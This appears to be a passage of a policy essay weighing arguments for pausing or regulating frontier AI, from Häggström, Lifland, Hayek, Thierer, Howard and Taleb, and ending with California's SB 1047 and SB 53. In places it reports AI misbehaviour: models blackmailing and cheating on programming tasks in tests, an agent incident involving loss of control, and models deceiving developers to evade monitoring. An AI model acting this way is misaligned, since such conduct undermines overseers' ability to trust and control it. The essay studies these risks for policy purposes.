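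Häggström revised the figure to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), after Amodei's second essay, in which Anthropic adopted its 14-day wait. He calculated that if six more generations of Claude separate us from an AI that nobody can stop, waiting 14 days for each would gain 84 days. He thought the real number of generations might be far smaller.

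The distance a car needs to stop shows what is at issue between them. It is

vt + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, t is the driver's reaction time and a is the braking deceleration. With a reaction time of one second and firm braking at 7 metres per second squared, the distances are as follows.

| Speed | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|
| 90 km/h | 70 metres |
| 85 km/h | 63 metres |
| 50 km/h | 28 metres |
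| 3 km/h | 0.9 metres |

Pacing makes sense if developers can recognise a dangerous system in time to stop. Häggström's fog analogy assumes they can't. Slowing to 50 km/h would save a driver who can see 40 metres ahead, but not one who can see only a metre. Amodei also expects researchers to use the extra time to understand their models better, but the analogy doesn't include the possibility that the fog lifts while the car moves slowly.

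The image also assumes the driver knows a canyon is nearby, whereas the normal-technology school would say the car is probably on a plain. Häggström makes an argument that needs much less certainty. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) begins with a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. A sane passenger would say no, which shows that even a small chance of disaster can be enough reason to refuse, and that the people at risk should have a say. But five minutes is a trivial benefit, and a passenger on the way to hospital might accept the jump. Anyone who expects AI to cure major diseases will therefore find the comparison unfair.

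The case for a pause also depends on whether AI development can be stopped. In *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence* (2026), Häggström describes a conversation with a newspaper editor who listed the political and commercial obstacles and concluded that "the die is cast". Häggström accepted that the obstacles exist but objected to calling them insurmountable before anyone had tried to overcome them. He argues that because nobody has built a dangerous superintelligence yet, people can still choose not to build one.

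That is true of humanity as a whole, but the image has one car and one driver, while AI has several companies and countries. If Anthropic stopped alone, OpenAI could continue. Häggström answers with the moral principle that anyone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay doing so. He therefore supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). The principle gives a company a reason to stop, but it does not show that stopping would prevent the disaster. That depends mostly on whether raising awareness changes what the other companies do.

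Finally, Häggström's analogy assumes that stopping is as safe for AI developers as it is for a driver. His driver loses nothing by waiting, but a country that stops may fall behind one that does not, and sick people may wait longer for treatments. Stopping could also increase the danger later. If companies kept buying chips and improving their methods without training new models, progress could be unusually fast when they resumed. Häggström mentions this "technological overhang" in his calculation but sets it aside to give Amodei's plan the benefit of the doubt. The signatories of the 2023 letter thought waiting would be pleasant as well as safe, because society could enjoy a "long AI summer" with the systems it already had. By late 2026, criminals were using those systems for cyberattacks, so stopping new development would not have made everyone safe.

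### Reaching a pause from trends and feedback

In *Crunch time is now more than ever* (November 2026), Häggström also uses the feedback framing to call for an emergency stop. He quotes a calculation that Ajeya Cotra based on METR's assessment of Anthropic. If the speed of progress doubled again within six months, and each later doubling took half as long as the one before, AI would reach extreme superintelligence within a year. Cotra called this reading naive, and it rests on a single measured doubling. Häggström also quotes Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research and put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. Those odds are compatible with Häggström's argument from uncertainty, since they leave the date very uncertain, but they mean there is some evidence about how close the danger is.

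The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, relied much more on modelling to reach a similar policy. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) estimated how much Amodei's measures would delay two milestones in what he calls the intelligence explosion.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
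|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These medians have wide uncertainty and assume that companies keep to the wait throughout. Lifland's model also suggests that Anthropic's postponement of its next training run by six weeks, a period Amodei had called "very substantial", would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research continues.

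Lifland commended Amodei for writing the essay and supported most of his proposals for testing and oversight. He was enthusiastic about waiting periods but wanted longer ones. His own group's policy is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. The group would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, it would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

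To get from the model to this policy, Lifland adds the premise that making superintelligence safe with high confidence will take many years, not one or two. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so a purely domestic slowdown would use up the lead before the work was done. Someone who accepted all his other figures but expected alignment to take eighteen months could reasonably prefer Amodei's plan. Unlike the duty Häggström describes, Lifland's pause also depends on what China does, because he thinks the danger could remain if only one side stopped.

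### The campaigners' own incentives

AI companies and campaigners both have a financial interest in how people see AI risk. A company needs investors who believe in its products, and a nonprofit that warns about extinction needs donors who believe in the danger. This doesn't show that anyone is insincere, but either kind of organisation would stand to lose money if it concluded that it had been wrong.

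Alarming claims attract attention. One employee's warning drew 142 million views. In November a Norwegian newspaper gave Häggström six pages under a headline about AI companies playing Russian roulette with humanity. In *Porträtterad i Morgenbladet* (2026), he declined to post the whole paywalled article, joking that he did not want to bite the hand that feeds him in the attention economy.

Reputation may matter more to people who have given the same warning for decades. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport suggests that long-time worriers took the recent progress as proof that they had been right, and came to see themselves as "quite literally the potential saviors of humanity." Critics also have reputations at stake. Newport had argued that AI progress was stalling well short of superintelligence, and the results of 2026 have made that view much harder to defend.

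In January 2026, Amodei complained that some of the least sensible voices on AI risk had become prominent in 2023 and 2024, often through sensational social media accounts, and had called for extreme action without the evidence to justify it. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz blamed the backlash against safety campaigners mostly on a coordinated effort by powerful economic interests and accused those interests of far worse sensationalism. Eight months after his complaint, Amodei also asked for a slowdown.

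Scott Alexander notes a different reason for suspicion in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. He writes that MIRI and its more moderate allies both hold their views honestly, but each also happens to think its message is better public relations. MIRI expects an unambiguous warning to rouse the public, while the moderates expect caution to preserve their access to industry and government. People should be most careful about the beliefs they would find most useful, whether they run a company or campaign against one.

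Anthropic was judged by whether its proposals required it to give anything up and whether its position followed the evidence. Yudkowsky does fairly well on the first test. He was warning about AI years before it brought much public attention, and when he declared that humanity would not solve alignment, he was also predicting that his own institute's research would fail. The AI Futures Project does better on evidence, because it has published dated forecasts and graded its own errors. An undated warning about what will happen "if anyone builds it" is less risky for its author, because the passage of time alone can't prove it wrong.

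### What would change their minds

Most of these advocates have said what would make them accept further development.

| Advocate | Condition |
|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2023 | Well-justified confidence that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Scientific consensus on safety and control, with strong public support |
| Häggström | A way to give AI the goals people want |
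| AI Futures Project | High confidence about how to build the systems safely, or failed talks with a China determined to race |

These conditions describe a solution to the danger, but not what would show that the danger had been smaller than the advocates thought. Amodei, on the other side of the debate, is no more specific. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, but does not say what would persuade it.

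Mechanize accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that no observation of present systems could refute. In an online appendix to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares cite blackmail by models in tests, cheating on programming tasks and chatbots that feed delusions as evidence of "alien drives". They give little weight to friendly behaviour, because developers train models to seem friendly. Mechanize replies that the bad behaviour looks human, and that millions of harmless conversations a day should also count as evidence.

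Yudkowsky and Soares can justify some of this asymmetry. Suppose a model behaves well in 95% of tests if its aims are good and in 90% if they are alien, and an observer initially considers the two equally likely. One bad result raises the probability of alien aims from 50% to 67%, while one good result lowers it only to 49%. But good results must still count, and ten independent ones would lower it to 37%. Millions of conversations with the same model are far from independent, since they all test the product of one training process. Results from many models trained in different ways would be more informative.

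Yudkowsky once proposed a good test for this kind of confidence. When well-known researchers at a conference agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. He concluded that people who could not make a two-year prediction were not basing their long-range one on a real model. He and Soares could answer a similar question by naming a good behaviour that, according to their theory, AI developers will be unable to produce in the next two years.

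## The unknown as an argument for free experimentation and for precaution

Pause advocates argue that governments should stop AI development because nobody can foresee where it will lead. Many opponents of AI regulation start from the same premise but conclude that governments should leave developers alone. They argue that legislators can't foresee what AI will do either, so the rules they write in advance will mostly forbid the wrong things.

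### Hayek on what planners cannot know

The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) gave the classic version of this argument in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, which asks whether one central authority or many separate people should plan how an economy uses its resources. His answer depended on who has the relevant knowledge. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a manager knows which machine is idle this week. Nobody can pass all of this on to a central board. The board would need statistics, which lump together things that differ in place and quality and so lose the details that matter. Hayek therefore wanted to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot", who can learn enough about the rest of the economy from prices. If a source of tin disappears, the price rises and people use less tin, though hardly any of them know why.

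In *The Case for Freedom* (1960), Hayek wrote that if people were omniscient "there would be little case for liberty". He valued liberty because it leaves room for what nobody can predict. A 2017 Econlib commentary objects that he overstated this, because people who knew exactly how they would use their freedom would still have good reason to want it. If so, part of the case against regulating AI does not depend on unpredictability.

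Hayek's argument fits everyday uses of AI well. A nurse or a shopkeeper usually knows better than an official which jobs a chatbot does reliably. The argument fits dangerous capabilities less well. Hayek himself allowed that well-chosen experts may have the best command of scientific knowledge, and whether a model can help someone design a virus is a scientific question. A few companies, rather than millions of people, have most of this knowledge, and Anthropic removed much of it from METR's published assessment. Prices do little to spread it, because customers pay for what a model does for them, not for the risk to everyone else.

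### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, has long defended a similar outlook under the name "permissionless innovation". In this view, people should by default be free to try new technologies without asking permission. Anyone who wants to restrict a technology should have to show that it will do serious harm, and governments should deal with most problems after they appear.

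In his May 2025 *Testimony, Hearing on "AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership"*, Thierer asked a House subcommittee whether AI would be "born free" or born in "a regulatory cage". He credited the light rules of the 1990s with creating a digital economy that provided 8.9 million jobs in 2022. States had introduced more than 1,000 AI-related bills in under five months. He asked the members to imagine someone in a dorm room wanting to build an AI application and facing hundreds of different definitions and requirements.

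Thierer argued that existing laws on deceptive practices, civil rights, defective products and product recalls already covered AI's harms. This assumes that people can repair the damage afterwards. The assumption is reasonable for a hiring tool that discriminates, because a court can award damages and order the company to stop using it. But if AI contributed to a pandemic, a court could not undo the damage.

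### Howard's case for openness

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, made an argument that takes catastrophic risk more seriously. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, responded to a white paper called *Frontier AI Regulation*, which proposed safety standards and possibly licences for the most capable models. His argument has four steps:

1. A general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that people will not misuse it.
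2. Regulators who insist on such a guarantee have to keep the full model away from the public and allow access only through a restricted service.
3. The people who still have the full model, including any who steal it, gain a large advantage. The advantage grows because they can use the model to build better ones.
4. If AI becomes extremely powerful, these people could become more powerful than any state, and nobody might be able to reverse this.

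Howard tests the licensing proposal against two futures. If AI stops improving before it becomes dangerous, licensing would be unnecessary and would help established companies, an outcome he thinks society could live with. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, licensing could permanently divide humanity into those who have it and those who don't. He therefore relies on the same extreme scenario as the pause advocates. His third step is a feedback process.

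He argued that governments should not hurry to regulate advanced AI because we do not yet understand it. People will understand it only once they have built it, he wrote, and a rushed law might be impossible to undo. He still supported regulating high-risk uses, making companies disclose how they built their models, and requiring safety checks before anyone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure.

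But openness can be irreversible too, because nobody can withdraw a published model. Howard quotes a comparison with leaded petrol to show that bad solutions can take decades to undo. The example also supports precaution, because leaded petrol was a profitable product, not a regulation, and companies developed safer alternatives only after legislators stepped in.

Howard has kept his position as self-improving AI has become a more immediate concern. Willison (2026) quotes a June thread in which Howard wrote that if a leading company really wanted to slow self-improvement, it should stop using its best model for frontier research and give everyone else access to it. He argued that the frontier would then, by definition, stay where it was. That would last only until a competitor used the model to build a better one. Howard also said he did not want a slowdown and would prefer to "open it up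 and democratize it".

### The ten-year moratorium

Congress debated these ideas in 2025, when House Republicans added a moratorium on state AI laws to a large tax and spending bill. It would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws that specifically regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. They could still have applied general laws, such as those against fraud, to AI. A House committee approved the clause by 29 votes to 24, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The House passed the bill on 22 May.

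Thierer had proposed a moratorium the year before, according to the R Street Institute's *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*, and called it a "learning period". His precedents were a 1998 law that stopped states from placing new taxes on internet access and a 2004 law that kept regulators from hampering commercial human spaceflight. In April 2025 he had described AI regulation as "premature" in *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*. "Learning period" and "premature" both suggest that legislators should wait because they will know more later. But most of his testimony in May was about economic growth, the confusion caused by conflicting state laws, and China. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Republicans saw the moratorium as a way to protect innovation in a global race, while Democrats feared it would leave consumers exposed to harm.

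Opponents of the moratorium argued more explicitly from uncertainty. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill without noticing the clause, wrote on X that nobody knew what AI could do in ten years, so restricting the states was dangerous. Dario Amodei wrote in the *New York Times* that AI might change the world fundamentally within two years and that nobody could say what would happen within ten.

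Supporters in the Senate tried linking the moratorium to federal broadband money, and then shortening it to five years with exceptions for matters such as child safety. The compromise failed, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. The lopsided vote is weak evidence of how senators saw the future of AI, because many objected for other reasons, including states' rights and child protection.

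Ten years is oddly long for a learning period. The 1998 tax law initially lasted three years, so Congress had to decide whether to renew it. AI also changes faster than the tax base. If the length of the tasks AI can complete kept doubling every seven months, the slower of the two rates Anthropic reported in 2026, it would grow about 35-fold in three years and about 145,000-fold in ten. Forecasts that far ahead are unreliable, which is a good reason not to fix policy for that long. Congress could have repealed the moratorium early, but only by passing another law.

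Hayek's argument also counts partly against the moratorium. Fifty legislatures that try different rules can discover things that one national legislature would miss, and a ban on enforcing state rules stops that experiment. Thierer answers that the states do not really experiment on themselves, because a company that sells its model nationwide may have to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. He calls this the "Sacramento Effect". His objection is good against state rules on how developers build models, but weaker against state rules on how a local hospital or school uses them.

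### Preemption after the Senate vote

Supporters of the moratorium then tried other forms of preemption, the use of federal law to override state law. In September 2025 Thierer told another House subcommittee that Congress needed "to act promptly" on a national framework (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*). Asking Congress to hurry while calling state rules premature is consistent if the national framework mainly prevents rules, but not if it contains detailed ones. The R Street Institute's *AI laws could stifle innovation, but broad preemption would be 'reckless'* reports that other experts at the hearing called broad preemption "reckless".

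| Date | Measure | Approach to state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Moratorium in the budget bill | Suspend nearly all of them for ten years |
| December 2025 | President Trump's executive order | Challenge them in court, and deny some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones |
| March 2026 | White House framework | Ask Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" |
| June 2026 | Draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | Override them for three years |
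| July 2026 | Proposed statement by the Federal Trade Commission | Treat them as invalid where they conflict with a federal scheme |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Bar new duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting |
| November 2026 | Trahan's outline of a revised FRONTIER Act | Keep those that protect people more than the federal law does |

Most of these details come from Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). By late November, Congress had passed none of the bills, and Democrats were due to take control of the House in January. The privacy group EPIC had argued at each step that the president and agencies could not override state laws on their own.

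The proposals in Congress became narrower over time. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group still thought the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced with Trahan as a cosponsor, would replace some state rules with federal ones instead of leaving a gap. The largest developers would have to publish risk frameworks, admit independent auditors and report serious incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte argued that AI was advancing rapidly and the rules had to keep pace, which is an argument from a trend rather than from ignorance.

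Trahan's version, known as "floor preemption", suits an uncertain future better than a moratorium does. Every state would have minimum protections, and some could try stricter rules that others might copy or avoid. But companies would still face different rules in different states, and somebody would have to decide which state laws count as more protective.

Colorado has shown that legislators can undo AI rules within two years, which weakens Howard's fear that AI laws might be impossible to undo. The state passed a broad AI Act in 2024. In May 2026, while the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were challenging the act in court, the governor signed a milder replacement that relies mainly on notices. EPIC complained that the new law dropped important safety and testing requirements. A national licensing system might be harder to dismantle, because the licensed companies would have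 an interest in keeping it.

### Precaution against ruin

The argument for precaution also starts from ignorance. Under the precautionary principle, as Taleb and colleagues state it, people should not take an action they suspect could severely harm public health or the environment globally unless they are nearly certain it is safe. Those who propose the action have to prove its safety.

Taleb and colleagues restrict the precautionary principle to ruin, which they define as harm that is both systemic and irreversible. Systemic harm spreads through connections until it affects everything. Irreversible harm rules out recovery, just as a gambler who loses all his money can't place another bet. Local harm stays where it occurs, and people can recover and learn from it, so they can weigh it against the benefits in the normal way. On this basis, Taleb and colleagues apply the principle to genetically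 modified crops but not to small-scale nuclear power, because a nuclear accident would be terrible but local.

Small risks of ruin accumulate when people keep taking them. If the risk is p each year and the years are independent, the chance of surviving n years is

(1 − p)^n

At 1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

| Risk of ruin each year | Chance of surviving 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
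|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Each year's risk may look acceptable on its own, but the same reasoning would justify taking it again the next year. The first row also shows why a good record is weak evidence of safety. Someone who takes a 1% risk every year will probably go ten years without a disaster. Taleb and colleagues compare people who rely on such a record to a player who thinks Russian roulette is safe because the gun did not fire last time.

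The calculation assumes that the risk stays the same every year. If it starts at 1% and halves every year, the chance of surviving forever is about 98%. So the accumulation argument applies to AI if each generation of systems brings a new danger, but much less if developers learn to make later generations safer. This is another form of the dispute over whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones.

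Taleb and colleagues also argue that scepticism should make people more cautious. Suppose a technology's effects average +10 on some scale, and anything below −30 is ruin. If the effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10, the chance of ruin is about 0.003%. With the same average and a standard deviation of 20, the chance is 2.3%. But if people could stop every failed trial before it lost more than 1 point, the wider spread would help, because it would add large gains without large losses.

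If the precautionary principle is reserved for risks of ruin, many state AI laws do not need it. Fake images and biased hiring tools do local harm, so legislators can weigh the costs and benefits of regulating them, and Thierer's complaints about compliance costs are relevant. Engineered pathogens and AI agents that copy themselves across the internet are more plausible sources of ruin. The moratorium proposed in 2025 would have suspended state laws on both kinds of risk.

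The precautionary principle also offers some support to opponents of regulation. Taleb and colleagues warn that adding a new intervention to prevent harm often creates new dangers, and they prefer to remove the source of the threat. A halt to building the most dangerous systems would fit this advice better than an elaborate licensing agency. But governments could not enforce a worldwide halt without monitoring chips and data centres. Howard fears such monitoring because he thinks effective control would require surveillance of personal computers.

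### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection in his 2003 paper *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. He argued that strong versions of the principle forbid every option, because every option, including inaction, carries some risk. An agency that approves new medicines slowly protects patients from bad drugs but lets others die waiting for good ones. People think the principle gives clear advice only because they overlook some of the risks. Applied to AI, a strong version would forbid both releasing a model that might help terrorists and withholding one that might help cure cancer.

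Taleb and colleagues reply that the precautionary principle applies only to risks of global ruin. Crossing the road is risky, but a pedestrian's mistake does not kill everyone else. They say Sunstein fails to separate local harm from global ruin. Restricted in this way, the principle no longer forbids everything. It allows delaying a medicine, for example, because the delay would lead to deaths but would not end civilisation. Sunstein later defended a narrower form of precaution against catastrophes.

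The objection applies again if both building advanced AI and delaying it carry a risk of ruin. Suppose that building it now carries a 5% risk of ruin, and that the AI would end other threats to civilisation that together carry a risk of 0.1% a year. Over a ten-year delay, those threats would carry a combined risk of about 1%. If the delay reduced the risk from AI to 3%, the chance of survival would rise from 95% to 96%. If it reduced the risk only to 4.5%, the chance would fall to 94.5%.

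Taleb and colleagues treat ruin as an infinite loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh. This doesn't help here, because both options risk ruin and so both have an infinite expected loss. People would have to compare the probabilities of ruin, which nobody can estimate well. When supporters of genetically modified crops cite famine, Taleb and colleagues answer that there are safer ways to reduce hunger. Someone who favours a halt to AI could similarly say that people can defend against pandemics without superintelligence. That may be right, but it is a claim about the alternatives, and the precautionary principle does not prove it.

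### What the two sides disagree about

Thierer, Howard and Taleb all doubt that experts can foresee the effects of a powerful new technology. They disagree about what people can undo, what people would lose by delaying, and who has to prove their case.

| | Thierer | Howard | Taleb and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would be hard to undo | The loss of America's lead in technology | The concentration of power under licensing | Damage that spreads through a whole system |
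| What should wait | State AI laws | Rules on developing models | Technology that could cause ruin |
| Why waiting costs little | Existing laws cover the harms | "We have time" | Safer alternatives exist |
| Who has to prove their case | People who want new rules | People who want new rules | People who want to use the technology |

Howard applies a precautionary principle to laws and recommends that regulators follow the medical rule to "do no harm". Taleb and colleagues apply one to technologies. Howard thinks that delaying a law does little damage, and Taleb and colleagues think the same about delaying a technology.

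Both sides become more confident when it suits their case. Howard writes that no data allow definitive predictions about how far AI can go. Yet to show that there is time, he cites a forecast of a less than 1% chance of transformative AGI by 2043. He also quotes two policy experts who say that fears of a new technology follow a "predictable trajectory" and fade as the public gets used to it. Taleb and colleagues warn that indirect effects make most planning fail, but they are sure that poor economic and agricultural policies cause world hunger and that genetically modified crops could do little about it.

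Thierer's testimony has the widest gap between ignorance and confidence. He told the subcommittee that costly and contradictory regulation was "a sure-fire recipe for destroying a technological revolution", and that pressure from European and state rules would keep Americans from enjoying AI's benefits and weaken the country against China. These are forecasts about the economy and international politics, where prediction is hardest. He could fairly defend them by pointing to the internet, which grew quickly under light rules, but that defense assumes AI will follow a familiar pattern and so no longer argues from the unknown.

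In a footnote on the growth that regulation might prevent, Thierer cites two studies of whether AI could cause explosive economic growth. If AI did cause such growth, it would also put unusual strain on the courts and consumer laws he expects to deal with its harms.

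## California's frontier AI bills and laws, 2024 to 2026

Legislators who accept that AI is hard to foresee still have to decide what to write into law. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred the release of unreasonably dangerous models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 it passed SB 53, a milder law that mostly requires companies to disclose what they know, and Newsom signed it. Both bills identify the most powerful models by the number of computing operations used to train them, with the threshold set at 10^26.

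### What SB 1047 would have required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill targeted models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", according to the article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Wiener was relying on the trend of developers using more compute to continue, and he expected the models that used the most to be the most dangerous.

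The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it and that computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. The bill also covered a company that gave such a model substantial further training, if that training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

Before training began, the developer would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down completely. It would then have had to test the model and could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm meant mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks or crimes by the model, or something equally grave. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

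The legislators expected the 10^26 compute threshold to go out of date, so their bill would have given the state's Government Operations Agency delegated authority, the power to change a rule without a new law. The agency would have set new compute thresholds by January 2027 and every year after that, with the approval of a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The board would have included experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, and people from the AI industry and the open-source community.

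The agency could not, however, change the $100 million cost test, which rose only with inflation. A training run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million when computing costs $1 per 10^18 operations. If the price halves, a developer can use 2 × 10^26 operations before reaching $100 million. The cost test would therefore have exempted larger and larger models as computing became cheaper, and lowering the compute threshold would not have covered them.

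### The arguments and the veto

Supporters of the bill pointed to dangers that had not yet occurred. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing that June, opens with a letter from current and former employees of leading AI companies, who warned of risks up to "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction". When critics said they feared for small companies, Wiener replied that the cost thresholds would exempt most startups. West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reports that he also argued California had to act because Congress had been slow to regulate technology. Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though it found some parts "concerning or ambiguous".

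OpenAI argued that the bill would "stifle innovation and push talent out of California", according to Linklaters' *A delicate balance*. This forecast about companies and engineers does not depend on whether AI's dangers are foreseeable. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li also criticised the bill, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he would not settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He objected that the legislature had acted without the evidence. He was not claiming that AI's future is unknowable, since a trajectory analysis is an attempt to extrapolate.

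He also objected to regulating models by size. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as large ones, he wrote, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He added that it would impose strict standards on even the most basic uses of a large system, even if nobody used the system in a high-risk setting. He wanted the state to consider a system's actual risks instead.

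That is a good reason not to rely on size alone. But a developer can estimate a model's compute before training, and can test its actual risks only after building it. SB 1047 would have imposed some duties before training, too early for a threshold based on test results to trigger them.

Newsom's third concern was adaptability, which he called critical for a technology "still in its infancy". He did not mention that the agency would have updated the compute threshold every year. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz found the veto hard to reconcile with Newsom's statement that developers must adopt safety protocols, since the bill's main effect would have been to make companies that spend $100 million on a model write, publish and follow them.

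### Disclosure as a way to get evidence

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he announced that Li and other researchers would produce the missing analysis of leading models, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, proposed a "trust but verify" approach.

Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report. Legislators face an "evidence dilemma": acting early may lock in rules that do not work, while waiting may leave society unprotected against a serious harm. AI companies have much of the relevant evidence and expertise, so the state can let them design their own safety practices, require them to disclose the evidence behind them, and give officials the means to check it. Later laws can draw on what the state has learned.

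The approach suits people who disagree about how predictable AI is, because both sides can expect to learn something from the disclosures. It works only if legislators get the evidence in time to act on it, which is also true of the modest start Amodei recommended in January 2026.

The California report favoured thresholds that combine compute with other measures. It also advised legislators to keep a way of changing both what a threshold measures and where it is set. In July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he was expanding SB 53, until then a narrower bill, to follow the report's approach. In an analysis that month, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection credited the report for an amendment that would have required developers to disclose when a model crossed a capability threshold.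 Such thresholds are based on what a model can do instead of how much computing went into it.

### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text in the AGORA archive of AI laws, defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a "frontier developer". Most of the law's duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

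The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

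A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces these risks. The framework must describe the company's capability thresholds, but the company chooses them. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models it uses internally, which is where self-improving AI would first appear.

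| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million | More than 10^26 operations |
| Who can change the compute threshold | An agency, with a board's approval | The legislature |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | The company must follow its own framework |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
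| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Main civil penalty | Up to 10% of the model's computing cost, then up to 30% | Up to $1 million per violation |

The penalties in SB 53 are small for the largest companies. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the maximum penalty equals about 13 minutes of spending.

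The rules on reporting incidents matter more for an approach built on evidence. A developer must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The developer must also report any case where a model deceives it to evade monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents' behaviour met these conditions for deception.

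Leaving out near misses discards most of the evidence. Suppose models escape control 50 times a year, and one escape in 100 injures someone. The chance that a whole year passes without an injury, and so without a report under the loss-of-control rule, is

0.99^50 = 61%

Officials would receive nothing in most years, although 50 incidents had occurred that they could have learned from. SB 1047 defined an incident as an event that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, including a model acting without a user's request. Newsom vetoed the bill for lack of evidence, but this definition would have given officials more evidence.

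SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from punishing employees responsible for assessing safety risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities. This protection applies even when the danger comes from a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

### Who can change the definitions

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to review recent evidence and advise the legislature, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, on whether to redefine "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Officials can only recommend changes, so the existing definitions apply until the legislature passes a new law.

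An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer. By September 2025, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators had responded to opponents' concerns by replacing this power with the yearly recommendations, dropping a requirement for independent audits from 2030, and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) likewise reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the law.

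Someone who believes that AI moves too fast for fixed rules should prefer the bill that lets an agency update them. Newsom signed SB 53, which is the less adaptable of the two bills in this respect. There are reasonable arguments for leaving updates to the legislature. An official who can lower a threshold can impose duties on hundreds of companies without a vote, and a company may start a training run under one rule and finish it under another.

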